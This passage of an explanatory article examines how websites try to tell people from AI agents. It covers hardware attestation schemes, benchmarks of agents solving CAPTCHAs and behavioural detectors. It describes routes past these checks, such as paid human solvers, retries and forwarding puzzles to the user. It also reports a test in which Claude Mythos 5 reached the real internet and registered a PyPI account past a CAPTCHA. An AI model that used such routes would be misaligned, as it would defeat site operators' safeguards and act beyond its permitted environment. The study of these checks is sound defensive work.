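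The cookie allows a much longer gap between the touch and the visit. It holds an encrypted time and a fixed label, but nothing about the person or the browser. After one touch in the morning, an agent can use the site until the next day.

CAHICHA has two modes. In strict mode, the proxy checks the maker's certificate against the records of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that certifies these devices. In general mode, it accepts any authenticator, and Mitra and colleagues concede that attackers could use modified hardware. The WebAuthn standard also permits software authenticators, so in general mode the proxy accepts the presence flag without evidence that a person touched a device.

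The paper argues that CAHICHA would force attackers to use expensive robotic hardware that they could not scale up. None of its experiments included such hardware:

- **Load test:** up to six simulated users sent about four requests a second at the peak, and none of the requests failed.
- **Flood test:** an attack program sent large numbers of web requests. It never answered the challenge, so the proxy turned all of its requests away.
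- **Survey:** 64 people rated the system, and 61% gave it the highest mark on mobile devices.

The flood test shows that a program can't pass the challenge without attempting it. None of the tests included a machine pressing a security key or an AI agent trying to get past the proxy. The paper nevertheless lists "zero" false positives for strict mode, meaning that no bot would ever pass as human.

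The CAHICHA paper also reports an average completion time of 12 milliseconds, which is too short to include a human touch. The server's own responses in the load test settled at 200 to 300 milliseconds, and Cloudflare's visitors took almost a thousand times as long as CAHICHA's reported average.

### Does Cloudflare still offer its scheme?

The scheme survives as a demonstration, but there is little sign that it is a working product. Cloudflare's help page, last updated in August 2026, still explains how to use it and links to a demo. But the demo page, Cloudflare's *This is an experiment*, states that the site is not part of the code behind the company's real challenges. The help page also says visitors without a key can solve a picture CAPTCHA instead, but Cloudflare says elsewhere in its documentation that it now operates "CAPTCHA free", so at least that part of the help page seems out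 of date. In 2022 Whalen and colleagues mentioned small-scale tests in a production environment, and Cloudflare's current pages don't mention a wider release.

Cloudflare's view of the problem has also changed. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), whose author also wrote the 2021 launch post, argues that websites should care less about whether a visitor is human and more about what the visitor does. It treats an AI assistant that books concert tickets as not meaningfully different from a person who books their own. It also says "we should stop" if attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only workable way onto the web, because that would exclude people who build their own devices or choose an unusual operating system.

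## Does an attested phone prove that a person is using it?

Few people own a security key, but most own a phone, and modern phones also contain trusted hardware that can sign statements about the device. Google and Apple both use this hardware as an alternative to CAPTCHA puzzles. Google asks visitors who seem suspicious to scan a code with a phone. Apple's system runs in the background and requires no action from the visitor.

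When Google (2017) brought its CAPTCHA service, reCAPTCHA, to Android apps, it told developers they could do "both the device and user attestations" through one interface. That wording distinguished evidence about the phone from evidence about its user. Google now describes its phone check as proof of "human presence", which makes it less clear how much of the evidence is about a person.

### How Google's QR-code challenge works

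In April 2026 Google announced Google Cloud Fraud Defense, a set of fraud-prevention services that includes reCAPTCHA. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presents a new "AI-resistant" challenge for cases where Google suspects fraud by AI agents.

Most visitors should never see the QR code. Google scores each visit, as in earlier versions of reCAPTCHA, and the website decides which visits to challenge. *Stop guessing, start challenging*, a post on Google's community site, gives the example of challenging any visit that scores below 0.5. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* add that a rule can also depend on the visitor's IP address, network or browser, or on a bot's verified identity. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* gives the example of a shop that shows the code during a risky order. The usual challenge is still a picture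 puzzle, and according to Google Cloud's *Configure challenge policies*, a website must ask Google to add it to a list before it can use the QR code.

Google Cloud documents the challenge as follows:

1. The computer displays a QR code.
2. The visitor scans it with a phone. An Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play services, Google's proprietary background software. An iPhone needs the reCAPTCHA app or an App Clip, a small program that runs without installation.
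3. The phone performs the verification in its trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor.
4. On Android, the visitor presses "Confirm verification" and then "Done". On an iPhone, she presses only "Done".

A visitor who is already browsing on her phone sees a button instead of a code.

The only steps left to the user are the scan and the button presses. The list includes no fingerprint, face or PIN check, so the challenge is closer to a touch on a security key than to a fingerprint check. It may be weaker than that touch, because a security key has its own touch sensor, and Google does not document whether the phone's trusted hardware detects the button presses itself. If it doesn't, software that controls the phone's screen could press the buttons, including an agent built into the phone's operating system.

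Google is still testing the challenge. PiunikaWeb (2026) traced its help page back to October 2025, half a year before the announcement. The challenge was in private preview in June 2026, and on 24 July Google listed it as a preview feature in the release notes, which show no further change to it up to 1 September. In a July copy of the help page, Google calls the challenge "experimental" and tells visitors who can't complete it to choose a visual or audio challenge instead.

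### What evidence does the phone return?

Google has published little about this. Its documentation says the check runs in the trusted execution environment. *Introducing the Evolution of reCAPTCHA* (2026), a webinar notice from a Google community manager, describes it as "secure mobile device attestation". Neither lists the claims that the phone signs. The website probably doesn't see these claims either. Google Cloud explains that in Fraud Defense generally, the website's server receives a verdict made up of a risk score and reason codes. Google is therefore the verifier, and the website relies on its judgement.

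Critics have mostly assumed that the challenge uses Play Integrity, a Google service that lets apps check whether a phone's hardware and software are Google-certified. Kushnir (2026), in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, states that the phone must reach the service's "device integrity" level and concludes that the challenge excludes GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android that comes without Google's software.

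The GrapheneOS developers also oppose the challenge, but their account contradicts Kushnir's. In *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*, they report that the challenge currently works on GrapheneOS if the user installs Google Play services in a sandbox, which confines it like an ordinary app. They also report that Play Integrity rejects GrapheneOS. If both statements are right, passing the challenge can't currently require the level that Kushnir names. Google might use a different form of attestation, or treat a failed Play Integrity check as only one signal among several. The GrapheneOS developers expect Google to introduce a stricter requirement later.

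### How Private Access Tokens work

Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, let people with Apple devices skip some CAPTCHAs. They build on Privacy Pass, which originally let someone solve one CAPTCHA and receive tokens to use in place of later ones. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, the design works with any kind of check, and Apple replaced the CAPTCHA with a check of the device.

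The IETF's *Privacy Pass Architecture* (2023), a draft of the standard that appeared in 2024, defines four roles. The client is the visitor's device, and the origin is the website. An attester checks the client, and an issuer signs tokens for clients that pass. For Private Access Tokens, Apple is the attester, while the issuer can be another company, such as the network operator Fastly. The exchange runs like this:

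1. The website refuses the browser's first request and replies with a challenge. HTTP Toolkit, which makes software for inspecting web traffic, notes that the browser and operating system handle this automatically.
2. The device prepares a token, disguises it and sends it to Apple.
3. Apple checks the device. If it passes, Apple forwards the disguised token to the issuer.
4. The issuer knows nothing about the device but trusts Apple's check, so it signs.
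5. The device removes the disguise and gives the signed token to the website, which checks it with the issuer's public key.

The disguise, called blinding, lets the issuer sign a number without seeing it. Its textbook form uses RSA, a widely used signature system. The issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All results are remainders after division by *N*. The signature on a message *m* is *m*^*d*, and anyone can check it by raising it to the power *e* and confirming that the result is *m*.

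To get a signature without revealing *m*, the device picks a random number *r* and sends

*b* = *m* × *r*^*e*.

The issuer returns *b*^*d*, which equals *m*^*d* × *r* because *d* undoes *e*. The device divides by *r* and has its signature.

Suppose that *N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2. The device multiplies 5 by 2^3 to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer computes 7^7 and returns its remainder after division by 33, which is 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get 14, and the website confirms that 14^3 leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the website saw 5 and 14. Without *r*, they can't connect the two pairs even if they compare records. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and process the message before signing it.

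Apple knows which device asked for a token but can't match the request to the website's challenge. The issuer learns only that Apple approved some device. CaptchaFox's *What Are Private Access Tokens (PATs)?* says the website learns "exactly one bit", which is that the client passed the attester's checks. This separation partly depends on who runs each part. The finished IETF standard also lets one organisation be attester, issuer and website at once, and such an organisation might still be able to link a token to a visit by its timing.

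Google's documentation describes no comparable separation for the QR-code challenge. Kushnir argues that Google learns from every completed challenge which device visited which website, and could use this to follow a device across sites. Friendly Captcha's *Google Cloud Fraud Defense* says only that Google's public documents don't fully explain what the phone sends or how long Google keeps it. Both critics sell CAPTCHA services that compete with Google's. Their questions are reasonable, but neither has shown that Google tracks people in this way.

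### Which claims do they support?

Educated Guesswork lists what Apple checks: that the hardware is a valid Apple device, that the user's iCloud account is in good standing and, optionally, that the device hasn't requested too many tokens. None of these checks requires a person to do anything, so if an agent operates the browser on someone's Mac, the exchange can run just as it would if the owner were using it. hCaptcha, a CAPTCHA company that accepts the tokens as one signal, says they "do not really address humanity verification at all". The company has a commercial reason to say this, but the design supports the claim.

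| Claim | Google's QR-code challenge | Private Access Token |
|---|---|---|
| The device is genuine | Probably, since Google mentions device attestation | Yes, if the website trusts Apple |
| Its software is unmodified | Google doesn't say | Apple can check for a properly signed operating system, according to CaptchaFox |
| It has acted only rarely | Google has published no limit | Apple can apply a limit |
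| A person acted | Something scanned a code and pressed one or two buttons | No |

When the visitor is using a computer, Google's evidence has a further gap, because it concerns the phone and the order comes from the computer. An agent can fill a basket on a laptop while the attested phone lies next to it. Google's documentation also doesn't mention checking that the two devices are in the same place. If there is no such check, the person who scans the code could be a paid worker in another country.

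### Does needing a phone make fraud too expensive?

As well as making a claim about human presence, Zhen writes that the challenge "is designed to make automated fraud economically unviable". Like the rate limit in CACTI, the challenge could work without identifying anyone.

Suppose that a phone costs *P*, passes *q* challenges a day and lasts *L* days before Google stops accepting it. The phone's share of the cost of each pass is then

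*c* = *P* / (*q* × *L*).

Kushnir puts the price of a suitable Android phone at about $30, though he gives no source. Whalen and colleagues reported a price of $0.003 per solved CAPTCHA, so $30 would buy 10,000 solutions. A phone would take 500 days to pass that many challenges at 20 a day, or ten days at 1,000 a day. These figures leave out the cost of the machine or worker that does the scanning.

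The argument therefore depends on how many passes Google allows each phone and how quickly it notices misuse, and Google has published neither. Google could plausibly detect large farms. In a 2022 talk to developers, Apple described rate limits as a way to recognise a device that is part of a farm. The GrapheneOS developers see no security value in Play Integrity, but they say Google can detect and block faked results at its "device integrity" level once people use them on a large scale.

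The value of what the fraudster wants matters too. If Google blocked a $30 phone after 20 passes a day for a month, each pass would have cost five cents. That could ruin a business that registers free email accounts by the million, but it would barely reduce the profit of someone who resells concert tickets for $50 more than he paid.

Kushnir expects bot operators to automate the scan easily, and hCaptcha says that attackers are already very familiar with automating phones. Neither reports a test against Google's challenge. In its webinar notice, Google claims that the challenge "completely blocks automated AI systems" and lists a live demonstration with a bot at a checkout, but it doesn't say whether the bot had a phone. Zhen's figure of a 51% average reduction in account takeovers is for the wider platform, not the QR code.

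As with CACTI, the economic argument fails for one customer with one agent, because she already owns the hardware. Her agent might operate the phone itself. More simply, it can leave the code on the laptop's screen until she scans it, and then carry on. In that case a person has taken part, and Zhen describes the purpose as getting "humans to be in the loop". But the steps in Google's documentation don't include showing her the order on the phone, so she could confirm a "verification" when the agent is about to buy the wrong seats.

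Kushnir's preferred alternative, his company's product, has the same limit. It makes each visitor's computer do a small calculation, which takes little computing power for one visit but a lot for a million. He says that a bot farm's costs grow exponentially with each attempt, but if the calculations are equally hard, the costs grow only in proportion to the number of attempts. Either way, a single agent's computer does about as little work as a single person's.

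### Who decides which devices count?

In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which would have let a website request a signed description of a visitor's device and software. In *WEI?*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could no longer protect themselves by sending an altered or randomised description. It also argued that the benefits would go to commercial websites, and would reach users only if those websites spent their extra profits on better service. Google dropped the proposal after criticism from browser makers, privacy advocates and standards groups.

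Several critics see the QR code as a return of WEI. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible...*, objects that it will let companies block people who use versions of Android without Google's software. In the longer edition on his site Pluralistic, he also warns that WEI could have let websites turn away anyone with an ad blocker. That worry applies less to the new challenge, at least for people browsing on a computer, because a phone's attestation does not describe the computer's browser. His objection about Android is stronger, because Google itself documents the need for Google Play services.

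Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reported that de-Googled phones would fail the challenge by default. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* discusses microG, a possible workaround that imitates Google Play services. But microG still contacts Google's servers, though much less often, and it needs the operating system to accept a false software signature, which can be a security risk. The challenge also affects people on Windows or Linux computers. If a website offered no other way to verify, someone without a suitable phone could not get in.

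A certified phone can also be insecure. The GrapheneOS developers say that Play Integrity accepts phones that have gone ten years without a security update but rejects GrapheneOS. They add that Google could recognise GrapheneOS through Android's more open form of hardware attestation. The developers have an interest in this argument because they make a competing system. If they are right, though, a website can get evidence that a phone's software is unmodified without accepting only software that Google has licensed.

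Apple's tokens raised similar concerns but met less resistance. HTTP Toolkit considers them "exactly the same concept" as WEI. The GrapheneOS developers think many people saw the tokens as harmless because few websites would lock out everyone without an Apple device. A website that relies on the tokens also relies on Apple's servers. In *Problem with Private Access Token (PAT)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reported that the tokens had stopped working for all of an app's users. After the fault was fixed, the developer was still asking Apple what had caused it.

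Website operators also have good reasons to use these checks. Stolen accounts, fraudulent orders and bots that buy up tickets harm customers as well as shops. Zhen argues that puzzles drive customers away and that silent checks spare most people from them. Fraud Defense also lets a website admit AI agents that identify themselves, so its purpose isn't to exclude all software. A check that stops most large farms may be worth having even if some agents pass. But much of the harm from the check falls on the people it wrongly excludes, who had no say in which phones Google would accept.

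For now, the visual and audio alternatives reduce that burden. The storage company MEGA has warned that Google might eventually remove them, according to CyberInsider. Google would have a security reason to do so, because its documentation says that sophisticated automation and click farms can sometimes get past visual and audio challenges. An agent that can solve a visual challenge doesn't need a phone as long as that option remains available.

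## Can puzzle CAPTCHAs still separate people from AI agents?

Published success rates for AI agents on puzzle CAPTCHAs vary widely. In one 2026 paper, agents solved 80% to 100% of some familiar puzzles but at most 5.9% of a newly designed set. The results depend on which puzzles the researchers chose, how many tries and how much time they allowed, and whether they checked only the answer or also how the agent reached it.

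### Tests from 2025

In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), Luo, Li and colleagues tested general-purpose agents and people on a varied set of web-page puzzles. The best agent solved 40.0% and people solved 93.3%. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025), Teoh, Lin and colleagues tested Halligan, a system they built to solve many types of visual CAPTCHA. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges. The 40.0% and 60.7% scores are hard to compare because Halligan was built for CAPTCHAs, the other agent was general-purpose, and they faced different puzzles.

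Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* evaluates AI agents on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, in which visitors must pick the squares of a picture that contain an object such as a motorcycle. Roundtable builds systems for proving that a visitor is human, so it has a commercial interest in showing that puzzles fail. Its agents used Browser Use, an open-source program that lets an AI model read and act on web pages through browser automation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. If the 75 trials were split evenly among the models, Claude succeeded in only one more trial than Gemini.

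A trial could include many challenges, because Roundtable told the agents to give up after five but they often lost count and carried on. The 75 trials included 388 attempts, and the success rates for single challenges were much lower than those for whole trials. Claude solved 47.1% of the simplest grids, 21.2% of the grids that replaced each clicked picture with a new one, and none of the grids in which one object spread across several squares. Roundtable didn't measure how well people do, but its own researchers found the last type easiest.

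Retries make a large difference. If an agent passes each challenge with probability *p*, and one result doesn't affect the next, its chance of passing at least once in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An agent that solves one challenge in five has a 20% chance of passing with one try and a 67% chance with five, so either figure could appear in a headline about the same agent.

### Puzzles designed to defeat agents

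By early 2026, newer models could easily solve some of the puzzle types from *Open CaptchaWorld*. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle that asked them to select an animal. Models also solved 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the solver swaps two squares of a grid to complete a line. Liu and colleagues explain that such puzzles break down into short steps, and an agent can check each step before moving on.

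They therefore designed 27 new types that are harder to break down. Some hide a shape in visual noise so that only its motion reveals it. In others, the visitor assembles a jigsaw from animated pieces or clicks on dots that appear for a limited time. A program generates 25 of the types, so a website could produce a new puzzle with a known answer for nearly every visitor.

Six models attempted the new puzzles through Browser Use. GPT-5.2 did best, solving eight of the 135 puzzles it attempted (5.9%), but it was too slow and expensive to run on all 519. The other five models solved between 0.9% and 3.2%. People solved 98.8% and took 31 seconds on average.

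The way Liu and colleagues chose the puzzle types explains part of this gap. They kept a type only if another model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved fewer than 30% of its samples and people solved more than 90%. A low score for Gemini 3 Flash was therefore built into the test. The other five models played no part in the selection and still scored below 10%, which suggests that the puzzles exposed a weakness the models shared at the time. But the result can't show how agents do on the CAPTCHAs that websites already use, because Liu and colleagues designed all 27 types.

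AI agents' weakness on a particular puzzle type may also disappear quickly once someone studies that type. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a written hint for each type, its overall score rose only from 3.2% to 6.4%, but its score on one type rose from 15% to 100%. A website that noticed this could drop that type and keep the other 26, but it would need a steady supply of new types that are easy for people.

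The 98.8% came from people with a background in computer science. Liu and colleagues also tested eight people without one, in age groups from 10–20 to 80–90, who solved 85.2% of their puzzles. The oldest failed nine of 27. One of the animated types loads more than nine megabytes of pictures for each puzzle, which would take a while on a slow connection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can be a burden for people with disabilities and suggest offering alternatives, but an agent could choose the alternative too.

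The paper's own figures contradict its conclusion that attacks would be "financially ruinous" however much computing power the attacker had. GPT-5.2's run cost $3,122, or about $390 for each puzzle it solved. But Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50 and solved 3.2% of them, or about 39 cents per solution. That would be too much for bulk email sign-ups, but a ticket reseller could easily afford it.

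### Puzzles that people actually meet

In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) started instead with existing websites. They selected 2,095 sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and sorted the CAPTCHAs they found on them into 18 categories. They then simulated visitors following links between the sites at random to estimate how often someone would encounter each category.

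These frequencies are used to weight the pass rate, so that common puzzles count for more than rare ones. Suppose an agent solves 80% of one type and 10% of another, for an unweighted average of 45%. If nine out of ten puzzles on the web are of the first type, its weighted rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%. An agent can therefore score poorly on a benchmark with many rare puzzles and still pass most of the CAPTCHAs it meets. The weights are approximate, since real visitors don't follow links at random and many websites show a puzzle only to visitors who seem suspicious.

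Wu and colleagues also trained their own model on artificially generated puzzles. Its average weighted pass rate was 9.4% higher than that of the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it is small for a current model (about eight billion parameters, judging by its name). Tests of general-purpose models may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by training a model to solve CAPTCHAs.

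### Clutter, difficulty and the solving process

In *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), Song, Su and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ten types of puzzle and varied the conditions. At first, each puzzle appeared on a clean page and only the answer counted. One variant surrounded the puzzle with irrelevant or misleading content. Another made the puzzle harder, for example by requiring a piece to fit more exactly. The last required both the right answer and a record of clicks and drags that was consistent with the puzzle's rules.

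The four models with the highest scores on clean pages did as follows, in tests from the first half of 2026:

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Process checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |

The first two columns cover all ten puzzle types, the third covers five, and the fourth covers eight. Scores varied greatly by puzzle type. All four models transcribed at least 97% of the distorted text on clean pages, so the original form of CAPTCHA gives almost no protection against them. The hardest task was clicking a series of icons in the right order, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at 55.5%.

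Clutter had a moderate effect, and checking the process had a much larger one. Song and colleagues define success in that variant as

*S* = *A* × *V*,

where *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *V* is 1 if the recorded actions pass the check and 0 if they don't. On the eight types with this check, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.0% when only *A* counted and 23.8% when both did. If it found the right answer equally often each time, the check rejected nearly three quarters of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71.3% to 45.0%, so by the same reasoning it lost a little over a third.

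Individual scores in HLL need some caution. On one puzzle type, restoring a picture from tiles, GPT-5.4 solved 36.5% when only the answer counted and 50.25% under the stricter check. A stricter check can't make the same attempts more successful, so the attempts or the puzzles must have differed. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though Claude's fall of 64 points is too large to dismiss.

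A bigger problem is that Song and colleagues' main results cover only models. People sometimes solve a puzzle in a way its designers didn't expect, and the process check might reject them too. Without scores for people, we can't tell how well the check separates them from agents. Song and colleagues also say that HLL doesn't cover the full range of commercial systems, which have their own rules for judging how a visitor behaves.

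### How low does an agent's score have to be?

Song and colleagues conclude that agents are "not yet ready to act as reliable human substitutes" on protected websites, while Liu and colleagues regard a pass rate of even 50% as a critical failure of the CAPTCHA. These conclusions are compatible because most of the scores in these studies are too low for a customer who needs her agent to pass nearly every time it buys tickets, but still too high for a shop that needs to stop nearly every agent.

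An agent that passes a share *p* of challenges needs 1/*p* tries on average. That is about 2.2 tries at 45%, the best score with HLL's process check, and about 17 at 5.9%. Even at the lower rate, an agent allowed five tries at Liu and colleagues' new puzzles, with a new type drawn at random each time, would have a 26% chance of getting in. So the shop also has to limit retries, which affects honest visitors who fail the first time.

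The software that connects a model to the browser also affects the score. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 135 puzzles with three such programs. It solved none with the first, two with the second and six with the third. A score therefore describes a model and its software together, as of the test date.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a CAPTCHA on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of security tests in which a configuration error had given its models access to the real internet. Anthropic confirms that in one test Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository for Python software.

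While trying to register, the model worked on the site's CAPTCHA from page 45 to page 140 of the transcript, according to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026). It got past the puzzle but met it again when it tried to log back in. TechCrunch reports that the model went through about 150 pages of reasoning in all before it understood what was going wrong. That is roughly 15% of the transcript, which is 1,022 pages long according to Capelouto's *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (2026). Capelouto writes that the CAPTCHA "stumped" the model, but this is true only of the earlier attempts.

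Slowness was much of the difficulty. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a description of the model repeatedly going over the same pictures until the challenge expired. Similarly, in Roundtable's test, GPT-5 clicked and unclicked the same squares until it ran out of time. More reasoning can even replace a right answer with a wrong one. Pogorelec (2026), in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, reports that one model rejected a simple script's correct answer and lost 20 points, while weaker models accepted the script's answers.

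A time limit on each challenge therefore keeps out some agents that would eventually find the answer. In Liu and colleagues' study, the models that reasoned most took between 16 and 77 minutes to work on a single complex puzzle, far longer than a website would normally wait. But a limit on one challenge doesn't limit the whole visit. Anthropic's test runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which gave the model time for many failed attempts.

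This was one run of one model against a small number of CAPTCHAs, so it can't provide a success rate. hCaptcha (2026), whose puzzles were among those the model faced, says its puzzles remain effective against agents because they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down, which reduces the total number of attacks. The outcome fits that modest claim. Delay matters a great deal to someone who needs a million accounts, but it didn't stop Mythos 5 from getting the one account it needed.

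Schneier contrasts the incident with unofficial reports that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game of CAPTCHA-like tasks. The game isn't a security product, and some levels leave players to guess the rules. One commenter on Schneier's post couldn't get past level 4. Finishing the game would be impressive, but passing a website's CAPTCHA on the first try and within the time limit is a different task.

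The three benchmarks from 2026 all tested older models. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and the models in HLL were available by the end of April 2026. Some puzzle types became easy less than a year after *Open CaptchaWorld*, so the 5.9% on Liu and colleagues' puzzles may already be out of date.

### People who solve puzzles for machines

Even if every person could solve a puzzle and no program could, an agent could still get through by showing the puzzle to a person, because the website can check the answer but not who worked it out.

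An agent can use the same CAPTCHA solvers as spammers, both paid solvers and the unwitting ones that Gummadi and colleagues described. A paid solution cost less than a fifth of a cent in 2020, according to figures from Nakatsuka and colleagues.

Harder puzzles would raise the price of paying people to solve them, but perhaps not by much. The first group of people in Liu and colleagues' study needed 31 seconds for each of the new puzzles, or about 115 puzzles an hour. If a worker at that speed earned $3 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, each solution would cost 2.6 cents, about a fifteenth of what Gemini 3 Flash's solutions cost. Attackers have more reason to pay people to solve a puzzle when software is less able to solve it.

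A time limit short enough to stop anyone from forwarding the puzzle and returning the answer would also shut out many people who solve it themselves. Forwarding may add only a few seconds, and honest visitors' solving times differ by much more than that. In Liu and colleagues' study, people took two minutes on average for the slowest puzzle type.

For a customer with one agent, the most convenient way past a puzzle is to solve it herself. The agent fills her basket at a ticket shop, reaches a puzzle and asks her for help. She solves it in half a minute and the agent carries on. The solved puzzle shows the shop that a person was available, which may be enough if its aim is to make bulk buying expensive. But it doesn't show that she chose the seats or read the price, just as a scan of Google's QR code doesn't show that the person with the phone has seen the order.

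### A correct answer doesn't identify the device

A puzzle also gives the website no evidence about the hardware. If the right answer is "three circles", the server receives the same answer from a person at a keyboard, from browser automation and from a machine that presses real keys. In HLL's terms, *A* is 1 in each case. A website that also checks the process sees the order and position of clicks and drags, but it receives these as browser events, which don't identify the mouse or prove that one exists.

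Requiring an attested mouse as well wouldn't make the puzzle a better test of whether a person solved it. The shop could admit an agent that uses a machine to move the mouse, and reject a person who solves the same puzzle with dictation software.

Real hardware doesn't make the puzzles easier for an agent. Many of the failures that Liu and colleagues observed came from choosing the wrong kind of action, such as pressing "Submit" on a jigsaw without moving the pieces. An agent using a physical mouse would have submitted the same unfinished jigsaw. Their agents also received a list of the page's buttons and other interactive elements with each screenshot. An agent that watches a monitor through a camera would have to find these elements in the camera image, so it might well score lower than the same model using browser automation.

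## Can pointer movement and typing rhythm reveal an agent?

In the HLL tests, a check on how agents clicked and dragged rejected many correct answers. Behavioural detection applies the same idea to a whole visit, usually without a puzzle. It gives the ticket shop a score without the customer noticing.

### How a session becomes a score

A script in the page records the browser events for typing, clicks, scrolling and pointer movement. A session can produce thousands of these events, so the detector reduces them to a few dozen measurements, called features. If a key goes down at 0 milliseconds and comes up at 90, and the next key goes down at 200, the hold time is 90 milliseconds and the gap is 110. The average and spread of the hold times and gaps over a session give four features. Others describe how many pointer movements there are per second, how far the pointer's path departs from a straight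 line, how long the button stays down in a click, and how far the page scrolls.

These tests rely on the idea that human muscles leave traces in pointer and typing data. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* describes human pointer movement as full of small adjustments, overshoots and corrections, and human typing as irregular. Bots often paste text all at once or type with unnatural regularity, and their pointers tend to move in straight lines or jump.

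A classifier then turns the features into a score. Its makers train it on sessions already labelled, for example as "human" or "bot". One common type, the random forest, is a collection of decision trees. Each tree compares features with cut-off values derived from the training sessions and ends in one of the labels. In the simplest version, if 150 of 200 trees end in "human", the session scores 0.75.

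The website still has to choose a minimum score, as it does with reCAPTCHA v3, the version of Google's reCAPTCHA that shows no puzzle. Raising the minimum from 0.5 to 0.7 stops more agents, but also more people. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the visitor is a person, because that chance also depends on how many of the site's visitors are agents.

Roundtable, which sells a competing detector, tested reCAPTCHA v3 on Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in 2025. Operator clicked the exact centre of buttons and repeatedly pasted text, yet still received a high "human" score. This single demonstration with a now-old agent shows that the scoring could fail, but not how often it did.

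### Detectors trained without agents

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, measured such failures more systematically. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and the company Kontext, trained four detectors on 5,000 sessions to tell people from bots. The human sessions came from a public collection of recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs. The researchers generated artificial bot sessions from statistical descriptions of three kinds of bot, ranging from one that produces no input events to one that imitates people.

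They then gave the detectors 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool. The ten tasks included filling in a form, logging in and reading linked Wikipedia pages. The detectors could label each session only as "bot" or "human".

| Detector | Agent sessions labelled "human" |
|---|---|
| MLP, a simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network designed for tables of data | 34.5% |
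| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones | 0% |

The weakest detector therefore let through about 400 of the 1,025 sessions. Choudhary and colleagues next trained three types of model with a third label, "agent", running each type ten times with a different random split of the data. In all 30 runs, the models found every agent in the test data and never applied the label to anything else.

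The researchers conclude that the original problem was the labels, since a detector whose only labels are "person" and "bot" has no label for agents. But they changed the training data as well as the labels. The new models, unlike the original detectors, were trained on hundreds of agent sessions. The researchers concede in a footnote that a two-label detector trained with agents among the bots would catch them too. That detector couldn't treat agents and bots differently, so a third label is useful to a shop that wants to admit agents on special terms. A shop that only wants to keep out software could manage with better training examples.

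XGBoost caught every agent with only two labels, which also weakens the claim about labels. Choudhary and colleagues call this success coincidental and brittle because it depended on the absence of scroll events and pointer movement. But they also report that the three-label models depend on much the same gaps.

### A sign of browser automation

Moving a mouse by hand produces a dense stream of small movements, and turning its wheel produces scroll events. Playwright can click without producing either. Choudhary and colleagues attribute their results to the missing movement and scroll events and to the very uniform duration of automated clicks.

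An agent pauses while its model processes the page and then carries out several actions in a burst. The researchers expected this rhythm to help identify agents, so they designed four features to capture it. None of the four was needed, because two features, such as the rate of pointer movements and the variation in click length, were enough to find every agent. The researchers therefore describe their detector as identifying automation software, not machine reasoning.

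This explains why disguising the pointer's path did not help. The researchers tested four disguises, the most elaborate of which replayed movements recorded from real people. The detector still caught every agent because browser automation was still delivering the movements. An agent that sends its input through the operating system or a physical device would leave different traces, but the study excluded both methods.

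Choudhary and colleagues calculate a detection rate of at least 99.98% from 22,990 predictions without a missed agent, but those predictions come from ten passes over the same 2,299 sessions, so they aren't independent. Most of the 1,025 undisguised sessions also seem to have been in the training data, because the training pool drew on all of them. A single test set contained about 154 agent sessions that the model had not seen, and a perfect result on that many is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 97.6%.

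A more serious weakness is the human data. People solving those CAPTCHAs used only a mouse and never typed, scrolled or moved between pages, whereas the agents did all three. A model could therefore learn that anyone who types is an agent, which would be useless on a real website. To check for this, the researchers removed every feature based on typing, scrolling or pauses between actions, and detection of agents remained perfect.

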